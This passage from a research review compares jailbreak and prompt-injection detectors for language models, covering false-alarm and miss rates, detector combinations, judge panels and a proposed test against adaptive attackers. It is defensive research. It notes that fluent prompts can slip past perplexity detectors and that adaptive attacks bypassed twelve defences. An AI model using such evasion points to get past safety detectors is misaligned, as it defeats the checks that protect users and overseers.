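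Changing datasets also makes false alarms harder to control. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) presents a method that reduced the average false-alarm rate on unfamiliar datasets from 47.3% to 32.6% but increased the share of missed attacks from 16.7% to 26.1%.

The SAA results give some support for combining detectors that work differently. Flagging a prompt whenever either the linear probe or the perplexity detector fires would catch every SAA prompt and keep the probe's coverage of other jailbreaks. If each detector had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate would be at most about 2%. Tehabsim and colleagues call perplexity a useful complementary signal but don't test such a combination. An attacker could also avoid the perplexity detector by writing fluent prompts.

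### What a direct test would require

Tests that combine several models are rare. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) adds a panel of judge models to a prompt-injection classifier and reports that the panel catches attacks that earlier stages miss. The classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.94 and the system with the panel had an F1 score of 0.91, but these are different measures, so they don't show how much the panel added. Judges that learned from the same teacher may also share weaknesses, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found for other language models.

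*Steering Beyond the Support* addresses unseen attacks by simulating the activations of a jailbroken model during training, without using known jailbreaks. It doesn't require features to stay the same across attacks, so it doesn't test the invariance proposal either.

Fixed tests can also make defences look much stronger than they are. Fomin notes that a 2025 evaluation used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

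In the missing experiment, researchers would train a detector on several jailbreak methods, each developed against several language models. They would train one version with a penalty for features that reveal the method or source model, and one without. They would then measure how well each version detects jailbreaks from methods and source models left out of training, with false alarms on real users' prompts held at 1%. They would run the same test on an ensemble of detectors built on different model families. Finally, an attacker who knew how each defence worked would rewrite the prompts to evade it.
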